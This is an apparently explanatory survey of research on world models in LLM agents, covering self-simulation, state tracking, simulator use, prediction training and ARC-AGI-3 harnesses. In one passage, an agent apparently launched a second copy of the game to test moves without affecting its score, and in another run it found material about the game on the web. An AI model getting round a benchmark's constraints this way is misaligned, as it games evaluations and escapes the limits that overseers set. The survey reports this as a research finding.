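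Here the files contain the transition function, so the language model needs only enough general knowledge to interpret them. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98.6 percent for consistency when the researchers repeated the same actions, which shows that it applied the files reliably but not that they describe a real iPhone correctly. The researchers used 205 such scenarios to test whether agents notice needs that users leave unstated. The best of 16 agents, GPT-5.2 Pro, fully succeeded in 48.3 percent of them.

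### Training the agent itself to predict

The Qwen team also trained an agent to be its own simulator, citing the theorem that general agents must contain a world model. They used reinforcement learning to train the 35B model to predict single observations. The model never called a tool or completed a task during this training. They then tested it as an agent without further training.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Before | After |
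|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | work in a terminal | 33.25 | 39.55 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing software | 64.47 | 67.86 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | fixing software | 42.18 | 47.42 |
| WideSearch | collecting facts from the web | 33.38 | 46.17 |
| Claw-Eval | everyday digital tasks | 53.60 | 64.88 |
| QwenClawBench | everyday digital tasks | 39.76 | 49.43 |
| BFCL v4 | calling software functions | 62.29 | 71.25 |

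The last three benchmarks use environments that were not in the prediction training. The team attributes the gains to the agent predicting results before it acts. In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list on a mail server that kept rejecting messages. Before the training, it wrongly predicted that the server would choose a delivery route before checking whether the recipient existed, and it ran out of time trying to fix the route. Afterwards, it correctly predicted that the server would check the recipient first, and it fixed the list of recipients. Across the terminal tasks, the share of correct predictions in its written reasoning rose from 69.9 to 78.3 percent.

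This fits the team's explanation but does not establish it. The team compared the model only with its earlier version, so some of the gain may come from the extra training itself, as it may for the agents that first learned to predict ALFWorld and SciWorld. Researchers could test this by giving a second copy of the earlier version the same amount of reinforcement learning on another difficult reasoning task.

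Better scores after training also don't show that an agent can use its predictions to choose between actions. Training averages over thousands of episodes, so many random errors cancel out, and the experimenters can check the trained agent in the real environment. A planner has neither safeguard, so a single false prediction of success can lead it to choose the wrong action.

*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent looking for a CD in a household game. The agent considered going to a garbage can where it was already standing. Its simulation described arriving and finding the CD, which raised the move's score from 6.82 to 7.47, above that of the best available action. The game's actual reply would have been "Nothing happens", and with that reply the score fell to 5.04.

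## Looking ahead: in the agent's own reasoning or with a simulator it can consult

An agent that can look ahead before acting can still go wrong in three ways. In the room with three keys, it could wrongly predict that the blue key will open the door. It could have a perfect simulator of the lock and never run it. Or it could run the simulator, see the blue key fail, and try the blue key anyway. A more accurate world model would prevent only the wrong prediction, so how much it would help current agents depends on which of these mistakes they make.

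### Keeping track of the state

An agent that reasons ahead without a simulator has to know the current state before it can predict the next one. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, measured how long language-model agents can keep track of the state. They use "world model" to mean the agent's maintained estimate of the current state, which is narrower than the usual meaning because it leaves out the transition function. After every action, one call to the language model updates a structured record of the state, and another reads the record and chooses the next action. The tasks ran in simulators, so the researchers could compare the record with the true state at each step.

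The agents moved objects between rooms and containers, found routes through doors that depended on keys and switches, or called tools that needed the outputs of earlier calls. Song and Cai varied state size, the number of things the agent must track, and state dependency, the number of conditions that must hold before an action is valid. They tested 16 combinations, with 100 runs of up to 40 steps for each.

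On the object puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time at a state size of 5 and never at 20 or above. A finer search at the lowest dependency put its limit at about 14. The limit was about 19 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for GPT-4o and 10 for Llama 3 70B. Song and Cai conclude that stronger models reach their limits at larger state sizes, but GPT-4o mini had a higher limit than the larger GPT-4o.

Song and Cai compare the sudden drop to water boiling, and argue that a gradual build-up of errors would produce a smoother decline. But compounding errors can also produce a steep drop. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 40 steps without a mistake in 67 percent of runs. That falls to 13 percent of runs at 95 percent accuracy and 1.5 percent at 90 percent accuracy. Song and Cai also chose the object puzzle for their main experiments partly because pilot runs had already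 shown a drop of at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring settings.

Their evidence about what fails first is more informative. In 71 to 78 percent of the failed runs they compared, depending on the task and model, the record's agreement with the true state fell below half before the agent first tried an invalid action. Both happened on the same step in most of the rest, and the invalid action came first in at most 3 percent. The median gap was two steps. In the object puzzle, Claude Haiku's record was 84 percent accurate three steps before the first invalid action and 39 percent accurate when it happened.

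Loss of state therefore usually precedes planning failure, but the order alone does not prove that one causes the other. A direct test would be to give the agent the true state and see whether it succeeds. Wong, Plaat and colleagues did this in *State Design Matters* (2026) with the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves three disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The best move depends only on the current position, so the agent doesn't need the history. The table shows the average share of disks on the goal peg at the end.

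| Model | Full history | Model's own short summary | Exact state from the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 3.8B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

Two of the models did better with a summary and better still with the exact state, so errors in the summaries hurt their performance. But even with the exact state, they were far from solving a puzzle that takes seven moves, though they were allowed 30. Most of their difficulty was in working out what to do from a position they were given.

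The way the state is written also matters. Wong and colleagues described the same position in prose ("Peg A has disks 2, 1, and 0"), as a dictionary (A: [2, 1, 0], B: [ ], C: [ ]) and as a matrix with −1 in the empty places. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.67 with prose, 0.27 with the dictionary and 0.22 with the matrix. Some models treated −1 as a disk or tried to take disks from empty pegs. DeepSeek-R1-14B rose from 0.33 with prose to 0.45 with the dictionary, a difference small enough to be chance. Ordinary code can check a structured record, as it did in the simulator that used a worldbook, but the model also has to be able to read the format.

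### Simulating every candidate action

Instead of reasoning ahead in whatever way it likes, an agent can follow a fixed procedure. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built WebDreamer for websites, where an agent cannot explore by trying everything because it cannot take back an order. On each page, WebDreamer goes through five steps:

1. A language model proposes several actions, such as clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" or typing "Disk" into a text box.
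2. The model reviews the list and removes actions that are not worth simulating.
3. For each remaining action, a model writes a short description of how the page would change.
4. A model rates each imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the program averages the ratings over several simulations.
5. The agent carries out the action with the highest average, which in this example is clicking "Electronics" at 0.8. It then reads the real page and starts again.

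WebDreamer can also simulate a further action and its result, but Gu and colleagues found that looking one step ahead worked best. With GPT-4o making the predictions, WebDreamer completed 37 of 100 tasks on live websites, compared with 26 for an agent that acted without simulating. On test websites that the researchers could reset, WebDreamer completed 23.6 percent of tasks and the agent without simulation completed 17.6 percent. An agent that searched by taking real actions and resetting the site completed 26.2 percent, but took four to five times as long as WebDreamer.

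The gain depended on which model made the predictions. With Qwen2-VL-7B, a small model, WebDreamer did slightly worse than the agent without simulation on two of the three benchmarks. Gu and colleagues then trained Qwen2-VL-7B on the results of 3.1 million largely random actions on web pages. After this training, WebDreamer did nearly as well on the live websites as it had with GPT-4o.

These comparisons don't show why simulation helps, because removing it also removes the text that describes each option. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* separates the effect of simulation from the effect of that text. The researchers ran a planner like WebDreamer in ALFWorld, the household game, and changed only the note attached to each candidate action. They tested 1,590 decisions with four candidates each and used a planning program to find the best choice. The table shows the percentage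 of decisions each model got right.

| Note on each action | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| The true next observation | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| The true observation with success and failure swapped | 57.9 | 77.8 | 75.5 |

True notes helped the models and false ones did harm, so the models were clearly using them. Their own predictions were the weak point. At every decision, one of the four actions was impossible, such as taking an object from a place the agent had left. Llama described 86 percent of these failed actions as if they had worked. The two larger models spotted failures mostly when they had already ranked the failed action last, so the predictions added no new information. Llama's accuracy rose by 5.0 points, however, when it read Qwen's predictions, which contained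 knowledge Llama lacked.

Over whole episodes, however, the same kind of prediction helped. Qwen's success rate on 134 new games rose from 81.3 to 90.3 percent with its own predictions, about the same as the 88.8 percent it reached with true observations. Yet when it imagined finding the object it needed, the object was there only 32 percent of the time. A note that just repeated what the agent had last seen in each place produced 6 of the 9 points of improvement. The agent's own predictions also made it return to the same places less often. Most of the gain therefore probably came from reminding the agent of what it had already seen, and some of WebDreamer's gain may have come from this too.

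### Leaving the decision to the agent

WebDreamer's harness simulates every candidate action on the list, so the agent doesn't decide when to use the simulator. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, made the simulator optional. They tested nine models that accept both images and text on four tasks: crossing a frozen lake, finding a location, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. At each step, the agent could act in the real environment or try an action in a copy of it. The copy was exact, so errors in the simulator's predictions cannot explain any failures. The table gives averages across the four tasks.

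| Model | Runs with at least one simulation | Success without simulator | Success with simulator available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

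Many agents rarely consulted the simulator, but consulting it more often did not help. Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost every run, and its performance dropped the most. On a separate set of questions about images, the simulator was a video generator. GPT-5 never called it, and access to it made almost no difference to any model's accuracy.

Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify how simulation had affected each case. In the four tasks, agents often repeated the same actions or kept revising their plans without making progress, and some misread the results. On the image questions, they tended to simulate a single guess and treat a plausible picture as confirmation, when comparing several possibilities would have been more useful. Success fell as the number of calls rose, though this may be partly because harder tasks prompt more calls.

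The researchers then told the agents to simulate before acting. The agents no longer failed to consult the simulator, but their average success on every task was still lower than without one. The main remaining explanation is that they failed to use the simulator's answers. However, in the published procedure, a simulated action counts towards the same step limit as a real one, so agents that simulated a lot may have run out of steps.

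The models in the ALFWorld experiment, by contrast, made good use of true observations. The harness placed each outcome next to its action, asked for a rating, and picked the highest-rated action. Qian and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what to simulate, keep real and imagined results apart, and judge when to stop. The two studies used different models and tasks, but they suggest that a harness should take over some of this work. In the online shop, agents that consulted a simulator only before buying also made gains, mostly small ones.

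Training can also teach an agent when to consult a world model. In *WM-R1* (2026), an agent for graphical interfaces learned to do this through reinforcement learning. It began with about four calls per task, many about obvious actions, and ended with about 1.8, mostly at points where it was uncertain or a mistake would be serious. Its rewards rose over the same period. Selective use does not guarantee a benefit, however. The system in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) shows the agent only selected predictions, and it beat other methods that use a world model in all four of its tests. But in the two tests on ALFWorld, it tied with an agent that had no world model in one and did worse in the other.

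### Training the agent to predict observations

An agent doesn't have to ask for predictions if training has already built them into its weights. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns from its actions and a score at the end of the task. The environment's replies are part of its context, but it gets no training in predicting them. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, added that training for agents that work in a terminal, using the combined objective

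loss = L_RL + λ × L_obs, where L_obs = −(1/N) Σ log p

L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss on the agent's actions. In L_obs, p is the probability the model gave each token of the terminal's actual output, and N is the number of those tokens. The extra term adds almost no computation, because the model already computes these probabilities. One of the models often solved the task in fewer than 15 percent of its attempts, but the extra term also lets the agent learn from failed attempts, because they still show what each command does.

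The weight λ has to be small. Shrivastava and colleagues used 0.05, and at 0.2 training could collapse, with the agent settling on behaviour whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task. The table shows the percentage of attempts that solved the task, first on 100 held-out tasks like those in training and then on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Starting model | Held-out tasks: ordinary training | Held-out tasks: with prediction | Terminal-Bench 2.0: ordinary training | Terminal-Bench 2.0: with prediction |
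|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9 | 63.7 | 2.70 | 5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B with expert demonstrations | 63.5 | 73.1 | 7.64 | 7.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3 | 65.0 | 5.17 | 10.79 |

The doubling for Qwen3-8B on Terminal-Bench was an increase from 12 to 23 successes in 445 attempts. The model that had already learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations barely improved on that benchmark, so predicting terminal output may teach some of the same things as demonstrations.

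The agents also became better at predicting the terminal's output in recordings of another model at work. Ordinary training barely changed this ability, even though it raised Qwen3-8B's success on held-out tasks from 34.2 to 54.9 percent.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, used a similar objective for household tasks and online shopping, with three changes. They trained only on the results of actions the agent had been less sure about. They weighted each group of attempts at the same task by 1 − (average score / highest possible score), so a group that always fails gets full weight and one that always succeeds gets none. They also replaced the usual loss, −log p, with 1 − p, and left out tokens the model already predicted well enough. The new loss reduces the effect of tokens that nobody could predict, such as random product codes.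 For a token with probability 0.01, the usual loss pushes up the model's score for that token with a strength of 0.99, and the new loss does so with a strength of about 0.01.

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the changes raised success from 70.0 to 77.9 percent on ALFWorld and from 60.6 to 68.6 percent on WebShop. A 7-billion-parameter model with a stronger training algorithm had less room to improve, rising from 90.8 to 91.8 percent on ALFWorld and from 73.8 to 76.7 percent on WebShop. The trained agents make no predictions when they act, so they run as fast as before.

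Not every observation is worth predicting. Wolfe, in *Agentic World Models*, describes a follow-up study of an agent learning Forth, an uncommon programming language. Training it to predict only the results of running code worked better than training it to predict documentation pages as well. In a web research task, the agent began to memorise pages after one pass through the data. Simulators of the online shop had the same difficulty with arbitrary facts. *Model What Matters* (2026) therefore trains an agent to predict only the parts of observations that its later decisions use. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) argues that the next observation may not contain what the agent needs to know about the environment, because the evidence can be implicit or spread over earlier steps.

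None of these agents has to write down a prediction before it acts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, trained a model with 2 billion parameters to do so. Before each action, it summarises what it expects to happen and states its chance of success. When the researchers introduced this format only late in training, the model wrote plausible forecasts with little basis. They therefore began earlier, with 200 billion tokens of recordings of agents at work. Another language model, which could see how each recording continued, had inserted summaries of what came next and estimates of success. The model then practised the format and went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for forecasts that came true and for accurate confidence. The reward for confidence was

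R = I − (q − I)²

where I is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated chance of success. A model that says 0.9 earns 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. One that says 0.5 earns 0.75 or −0.25. If it is in fact right half the time, saying 0.9 earns 0.09 on average and saying 0.5 earns 0.25, so an honest estimate pays best.

The table shows average scores on seven sets of search questions after ordinary reinforcement learning, without the extra rewards.

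| Early training recordings | Agent writes no forecasts | Agent writes forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.1 | 47.0 |
| With summaries of what came next | 45.2 | 49.1 |

The early training helped only when the agent also wrote forecasts, and forecasts helped much more after the early training. The extra rewards raised the score to 50.6. The best competing method, which forecast what would happen without stating the chance of success, reached 48.7. On competition mathematics, the full method scored only slightly higher than its closest competitor, 29.5 percent to 28.6.

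## Unfamiliar games: rules held in prose or written as a program

A language model that predicts how a terminal or an online shop will respond has been trained on a lot of text about terminals and shops. Testing how well an agent learns unfamiliar rules therefore requires environments that nobody has written about. The ARC Prize Foundation built 135 of them in its own game studio for a benchmark released in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the benchmark's design and scoring.

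### Games without instructions

Each game has at least six levels. The agent sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do, what the shapes are or what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and relied only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The first level is easy enough to act as a tutorial, and later levels combine its rules with new ones. The game waits for each move, so fast reactions don't help.

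The score is called relative human action efficiency, or RHAE. Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time, and the foundation took the action count of the upper-median player on each level as the baseline. If the baseline is h actions and the agent needs a, then

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

In the game VC33, the sixth level takes about 50 actions. An agent that takes 100 actions scores (50/100)² = 0.25, and one that takes 40 would score 1.56, which the cap reduces to 1.15. Each level is weighted by its number, so the sixth of VC33's seven levels carries 6/28 of the weight, and the slower agent loses about 16 of the game's 100 points there. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent stuck on level 6 can score at most 15/28, or 54 percent.

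An agent can reason, run code and simulate moves without penalty, but every experiment in the game itself lowers its score. This scoring therefore rewards an accurate world model more directly than most benchmarks do.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on hidden games, at 0.50 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40, GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 and Grok 4.20 scored 0.10. At least two of the ten human players had completed every game the foundation accepted.

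### Writing the rules as a program

The first serious attempts to raise these scores had the model write its rules as code. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) gave a coding agent empty Python templates to fill in for working out the state from the screen, predicting the next state, and planning. One helper program replayed all the recorded actions and checked that the agent's code reproduced what the game had shown. Another carried out plans one action at a time and stopped at the first wrong prediction. A controller also repeatedly prompted the agent to simplify its code by replacing special cases with general rules, because a shorter program that fits the same observations is more likely to work on the next level.

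With GPT-5.5, this agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12 percent. With GPT-5.4, it completed 8 and scored 41.29 percent. Results on individual games varied a lot, and the older model sometimes did better. On FT09, GPT-5.4 scored 100 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 57.80 percent.

Earlier versions of the setup also showed that an agent may look for a better simulator than its own code. In one run, the agent appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could have tried moves without affecting its score. In another, it appears to have found material about the game on the web. Rodionov discarded the results from these versions, cut off internet access and blocked second copies.

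Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, developed the approach further. In their harness, also called Schema, the agent writes a program P of the form

(predicted observation, next internal state) = P(internal state, observation, action)

The internal state holds whatever the screen doesn't show, such as a tile's colour before a piece covered it. In the game LS20, the player must carry a symbol to a goal before running out of energy, and the symbol must match the goal's in shape and colour. On the third level, the agent's program reproduced all 138 transitions seen so far. It then predicted that the symbol would stay orange after the next move, but the symbol turned blue.

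The harness cancelled the rest of the plan and gave the agent both the prediction and the real result. In a replay of the whole history, that step was the only mismatch in 139. The agent had met a marker that changes the symbol's colour, so it added a rule for the marker and ran the replay again, and the program got all 139 steps right. Replaying every step matters because a fix for one can break the prediction of another. In these games, new levels add rules but leave the old ones in force, so a wrong prediction means the program was incomplete, not that the environment had changed.

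The agent then asked for a plan. A breadth-first search, which tries shorter plans before longer ones, ran rollouts in P and explored 795 distinct states. It found a 15-step route to the end of the level without taking any actions in the game. The harness carries out such a plan step by step and doesn't need to call the language model again as long as each prediction matches the screen.

Zeng and colleagues tested Schema on the 25 public games and compared it with two other harnesses running the same models. The first, the foundation's basic harness, provides no tools, and the models scored from 1.2 to 20.2 percent with it. The second was the companies' own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which can keep notes and run programs. The table gives the scores in percent.

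| Model | Coding harness | Schema | Games completed with Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7 | 99.2 | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3 | 96.7 | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4 | 91.8 | 24 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4 | 86.1 | 22 of 25 |

With Fable 5, Schema finished all 183 levels using 57 percent as many actions as the human baseline. The coding agents could write their own simulators, so the gap of 34 to 41 points comes from how Schema organises the work, including its replay, search and automatic stop.

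### Taking the harness apart

Zeng and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to find out which ones matter. They used only Claude Opus 4.8 and the ten public games that take people the most actions. These games have 75 levels in total, and the limit was 2,000 actions per game.

| Version | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete harness | 72.9 |
| No replay of the history | 62.3 |
| No search for plans | 59.2 |
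| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8 |
| No check of predictions during a plan | 52.4 |

The recorded games show how the program and the replay each help. On one level of CN04, a puzzle about fitting connectors together, the agent with prose rules kept reconsidering how the connectors worked and took 1,219 actions. The agent with a program listed the possible arrangements, ruled out those in which pieces overlapped, and took 279 actions. In AR25, a game about reflections, an agent that did not check its program by replaying recorded moves changed its rule for identifying the selected piece. The change helped on the current level, but the program, which had reproduced all 16 recorded moves from the first level, now reproduced only one.

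The other two parts of the harness, search and checks, concern the use of a good model. At the start of level 5 of LS20, the agent without search had a program that passed all 252 checks against its history. It still planned its routes by reasoning and needed 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete harness. On level 2, the agent without checks believed that refuelling stations were reusable. A station disappeared after use on the first move of a 43-action plan, but the agent continued the plan for another 42 moves until it ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58 percent of this agent's actions came after a prediction in the same plan had failed.

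The version without checks did worse than the one with prose rules because a program makes it easy to commit to a long plan, and a wrong rule does more damage in a long plan than in a short one.

The differences between the versions are less certain than they appear in the table. In Zeng and colleagues' main experiment, which covered all 25 games, the complete harness with the same model averaged 84.8 percent on these ten, about 12 points higher than in the ablation. The action limit can't explain the gap, because the main run earned its points in fewer than 1,000 actions per game. If the settings were otherwise the same, two runs of one system can differ by about 12 points, so the 14-point loss from writing rules in prose and the 11-point loss from removing the replay could each be partly chance. The 20-point loss from removing the checks is harder to explain that way.

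### High scores without a program

Zeng and colleagues conclude that frontier models can already understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to apply what they know. On this reading, the models lacked a way to put their knowledge into a form that could be run and checked. The low scores in the basic harness are weak evidence for this, however, because that harness keeps the model's reply for the next move but discards the reasoning behind it. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reported that GPT-5.6 did three times as well when it kept its reasoning between moves and summarised old context instead of cutting it off. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup for official scores to keep comparisons between companies fair.

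A system with no program is a stronger test of this interpretation. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a model each screen as an image and stores every frame the game has shown. The agent writes its rules and plans as prose in two files, and it can call up an old frame at any time, enlarge part of it or compare it with another. Han and colleagues started from the official harness, added one feature at a time and measured GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games.

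| Harness | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Official harness, screens as text | 13.33 |
| Screens as images | 47.32 |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation | 65.82 |
| Notes in two files | 70.05 |
| All past frames available | 94.10 |
| Exact pixel values on request | 99.00 |

The final score is higher than Schema's 96.7 percent with the same model and effort. With Claude Opus 5, VISTA scored 100 percent in 7,302 actions, compared with 17,135 for the human baseline. So the strongest models of mid-2026 do not need a program for these games.

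The biggest gain after the switch to images came from access to past frames. An agent with these frames can check a rule against what happened, while an agent with only notes has to rely on its own earlier descriptions, which may be wrong or leave out the detail that matters. Schema's replay does this check automatically. The images themselves mattered less than they first seem to, because the full VISTA harness did about as well when Han and colleagues gave it screens as text. Text took roughly 4,000 tokens per screen, compared with 308 for an image, so in the bare harness it may simply have filled the context sooner.

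VISTA doesn't contradict Schema's ablation, since the two used different models. Opus 4.8 scored well below Sol in the coding harness and in Schema. A weaker model may need a program to work out consequences of its rules that a stronger model can work out in its reasoning. Running the prose version of Schema with Sol would test this.

### What players know before they start

Zeng and colleagues ran these games only on models trained on data from before the March release, so the models can't have memorised most of the solutions, although ARC Prize had shown a few games in a 2025 preview. They could still have learned a lot about keys, mirrors and moving enemies in general. One way to estimate how much that helps is to observe a learner that lacks this knowledge.

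In November, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) tested a learned dynamics model in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* They trained a network with 35 million parameters on recordings of people playing some of the games. Then they gave it recordings of a game it had never seen, asked it to predict each next screen, and updated its weights after every step. They counted an exposure each time a rule took effect. They scored only the cells that the rule changed, because copying the previous screen gets 98.8 percent of all cells right.

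The researchers followed 69 rules in 20 public games and counted a rule as learned once the network's average accuracy on it stayed at 70 percent or above. The network learned half the rules within 36 exposures and 62 percent within 100. In LS20, the agent using Schema wrote the colour rule after a single exposure. This is only one case, and nobody has counted exposures for Schema in the same way, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the language model's general knowledge explains much of it.

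But general knowledge is not sufficient. Onoda and colleagues also tested Qwen3.8-Flash, a language model that read all the earlier screens and actions as text and predicted the next screen directly. It was the best of the alternatives they tested, but the small network learned more than twice as many rules within 100 exposures. Qwen3.8-Flash is weaker than the models in Schema's tests. It also had to produce all 4,096 cells itself, so it may have recognised some rules and still put the changes in the wrong cells. With a program, the model only has to state the rule, and the computer works out the cells.

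The study leaves out reaching the goal and any rule that usually takes effect fewer than three times, such as picking up the only key on a level. In these cases, an agent has to rely most on what it already knows.

People also bring prior knowledge to unfamiliar games. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud while they played the public games, and compared 144 successful human runs with published runs by language models. In 4.0 percent of cases, a person correctly described a rule before it first took effect. Agents using VISTA, Schema and a similar harness called OPINE-World did so in 7.3 to 11.3 percent of cases. Analogies were about equally common, appearing in 26 percent of the human runs and 22 percent of the successful model runs. One player took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games, and one VISTA agent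 compared a game to peg solitaire.

The clearest difference was in precision. Half of the human runs contained a rough description, such as an enemy that "follows" the player, with no mention of its delay, compared with 14.3 percent of the successful model runs. One person used this rough rule to plan a detour that would lure the enemy away, so a vague model of the environment can be good enough to plan with. When speaking, people may also leave out details they know, so the difference in understanding is probably smaller than the difference in their descriptions. People corrected 11 of their 15 mistakes about the rules, and the models corrected 451 of 593.

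### Results on the hidden games

Schema, VISTA and Rodionov's agent all earned their scores on public games, which the foundation made easier than the hidden ones and does not accept as a measure of progress. The hidden games also use largely different rules. Of these, 55 are semi-private, for testing models that companies run on their own servers, and 55 are fully private, for a competition.

A harness tuned on a few games can fail on others. In early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of the game TR87 but left it at 0 on BP35. Neither game was among the three its designers had worked with. GPT-5.5 scored 58.12 percent on public games in Rodionov's system, but its official score on the semi-private set was 0.43 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The harnesses and the games both differed,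 so the two scores don't show how much of Rodionov's gain would carry over.

Newer models have since done very well on the semi-private games without a program. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 in two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 percent at best in the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The other harness, a provider adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. With it, Astra scored 99.9 percent, and at least 96.7 percent at every reasoning-effort setting. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

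Astra could not run code in either harness, so it held the rules in its reasoning and notes. This makes it the strongest case so far of an implicit world model replacing a simulator in an unfamiliar environment. In the standard harness, Astra wrote its notes in a compact shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". However, nobody outside OpenAI can read the hidden reasoning or rule out that the company's servers run tools during it. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, in a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra still wrote simulators. For a maze with guards and patrols, it built separate programs for navigation, combat and patrol routes, and another to check its predictions against the game.

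ARC Prize's *Results* lists the latest official scores as 100.00 percent for GPT-6.2, 99.09 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 for Claude Fable 5.2. Scores still depend heavily on the harness. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent with the adapter but 70.3 percent in the standard harness, where Fable 5.2 led with 81.2.

The competition on the fully private games allows only systems that run offline on limited hardware. The winning entry scored 72.56 percent in December, and nobody claimed the grand prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with a compressed open model on a single graphics card. Its agents tested ideas with short bursts of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files. Frieder credits the score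 to the combination of many such choices, not to any single one.

### Longer games and stricter tests

On ARC-AGI-3, a program can hardly improve on Astra's reasoning, so Zeng and colleagues also ran Schema with Astra on two benchmarks released after Astra's training cutoff.

DiG-bench consists of text games whose rules and winning conditions the player must discover within a few lives and a limited number of steps. In one game, the agent may ask whether strings of the letters a to d satisfy a hidden rule, and then must classify new strings, losing a life for each mistake. Schema's agent first guessed that valid strings end in "a". When the game rejected "ba", it changed the rule to strings that start and end in "a". When the game accepted "ac", it changed the rule again, to strings with more a's than b's. It tested this rule on three more strings, confirmed that the program encoding the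 rule matched its whole history, and then classified all eight new strings correctly.

The table shows how many of the 21 public games Astra won, averaged over three runs.

| Reasoning effort | Basic harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 8.7 | 19.3 |
| High | 15.0 | 19.7 |
| Maximum | 18.0 | 20.3 |

Schema's advantage over the basic harness shrinks as the model reasons longer. Schema at medium effort did slightly better than the basic harness at maximum effort, so the program seems to replace some of the reasoning here. Schema also cost about 15 percent less per completed level. The basic harness lacks both Schema's program and its memory, and this experiment doesn't separate their effects.

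MazeBench has 256 connected rooms and 100 gems. After 20,673 actions, Astra had collected 23 gems in Codex and 30 in Schema. The Schema run reached 33 gems and 139 rooms after 27,819 actions. The 50 best human players had a median of 29 gems and 137 rooms and took 65,876 actions on average, though the very best collected 80 gems. Each system was run only once.

Over such a long run, the language model's context fills up many times, and each time the harness replaces older text with a summary, while Schema's program stays in its file. After about 20,000 actions, the program had 2,012 lines, while a version of the harness that kept its rules in prose had 6,133 lines of notes. Around action 2,600, the agent discovered that a player on ice slides until something blocks the way or the ice ends. Almost 25,000 actions and at least 20 summaries later, it entered another icy room, added the room's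 layout to the program without changing any existing functions, and searched for a route to the gem. The route took 38 actions, and the program correctly predicted the result of each one.

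## Terminal tasks in an environment that has been altered

Language models know terminals much better than they know an unfamiliar game. They can write a long chain of commands before seeing any output, assuming that a directory is writable or that a tool behaves as usual. These assumptions come from an implicit world model of typical machines, and they may be wrong on the machine the agent is using.

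In September 2026, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues tested agents on terminal tasks in altered environments in *When Successful Strategies Fail*. They took tasks that an agent could solve, found an assumption that the solution relied on but the instructions never mentioned, and changed the machine to make that assumption false. They call such a change an environmental novelty. The instructions and the tests for success stay the same, the task can still be solved, and nobody tells the agent about the change. The change is made before the agent starts, so the transition function is unusual but stays fixed during the task.

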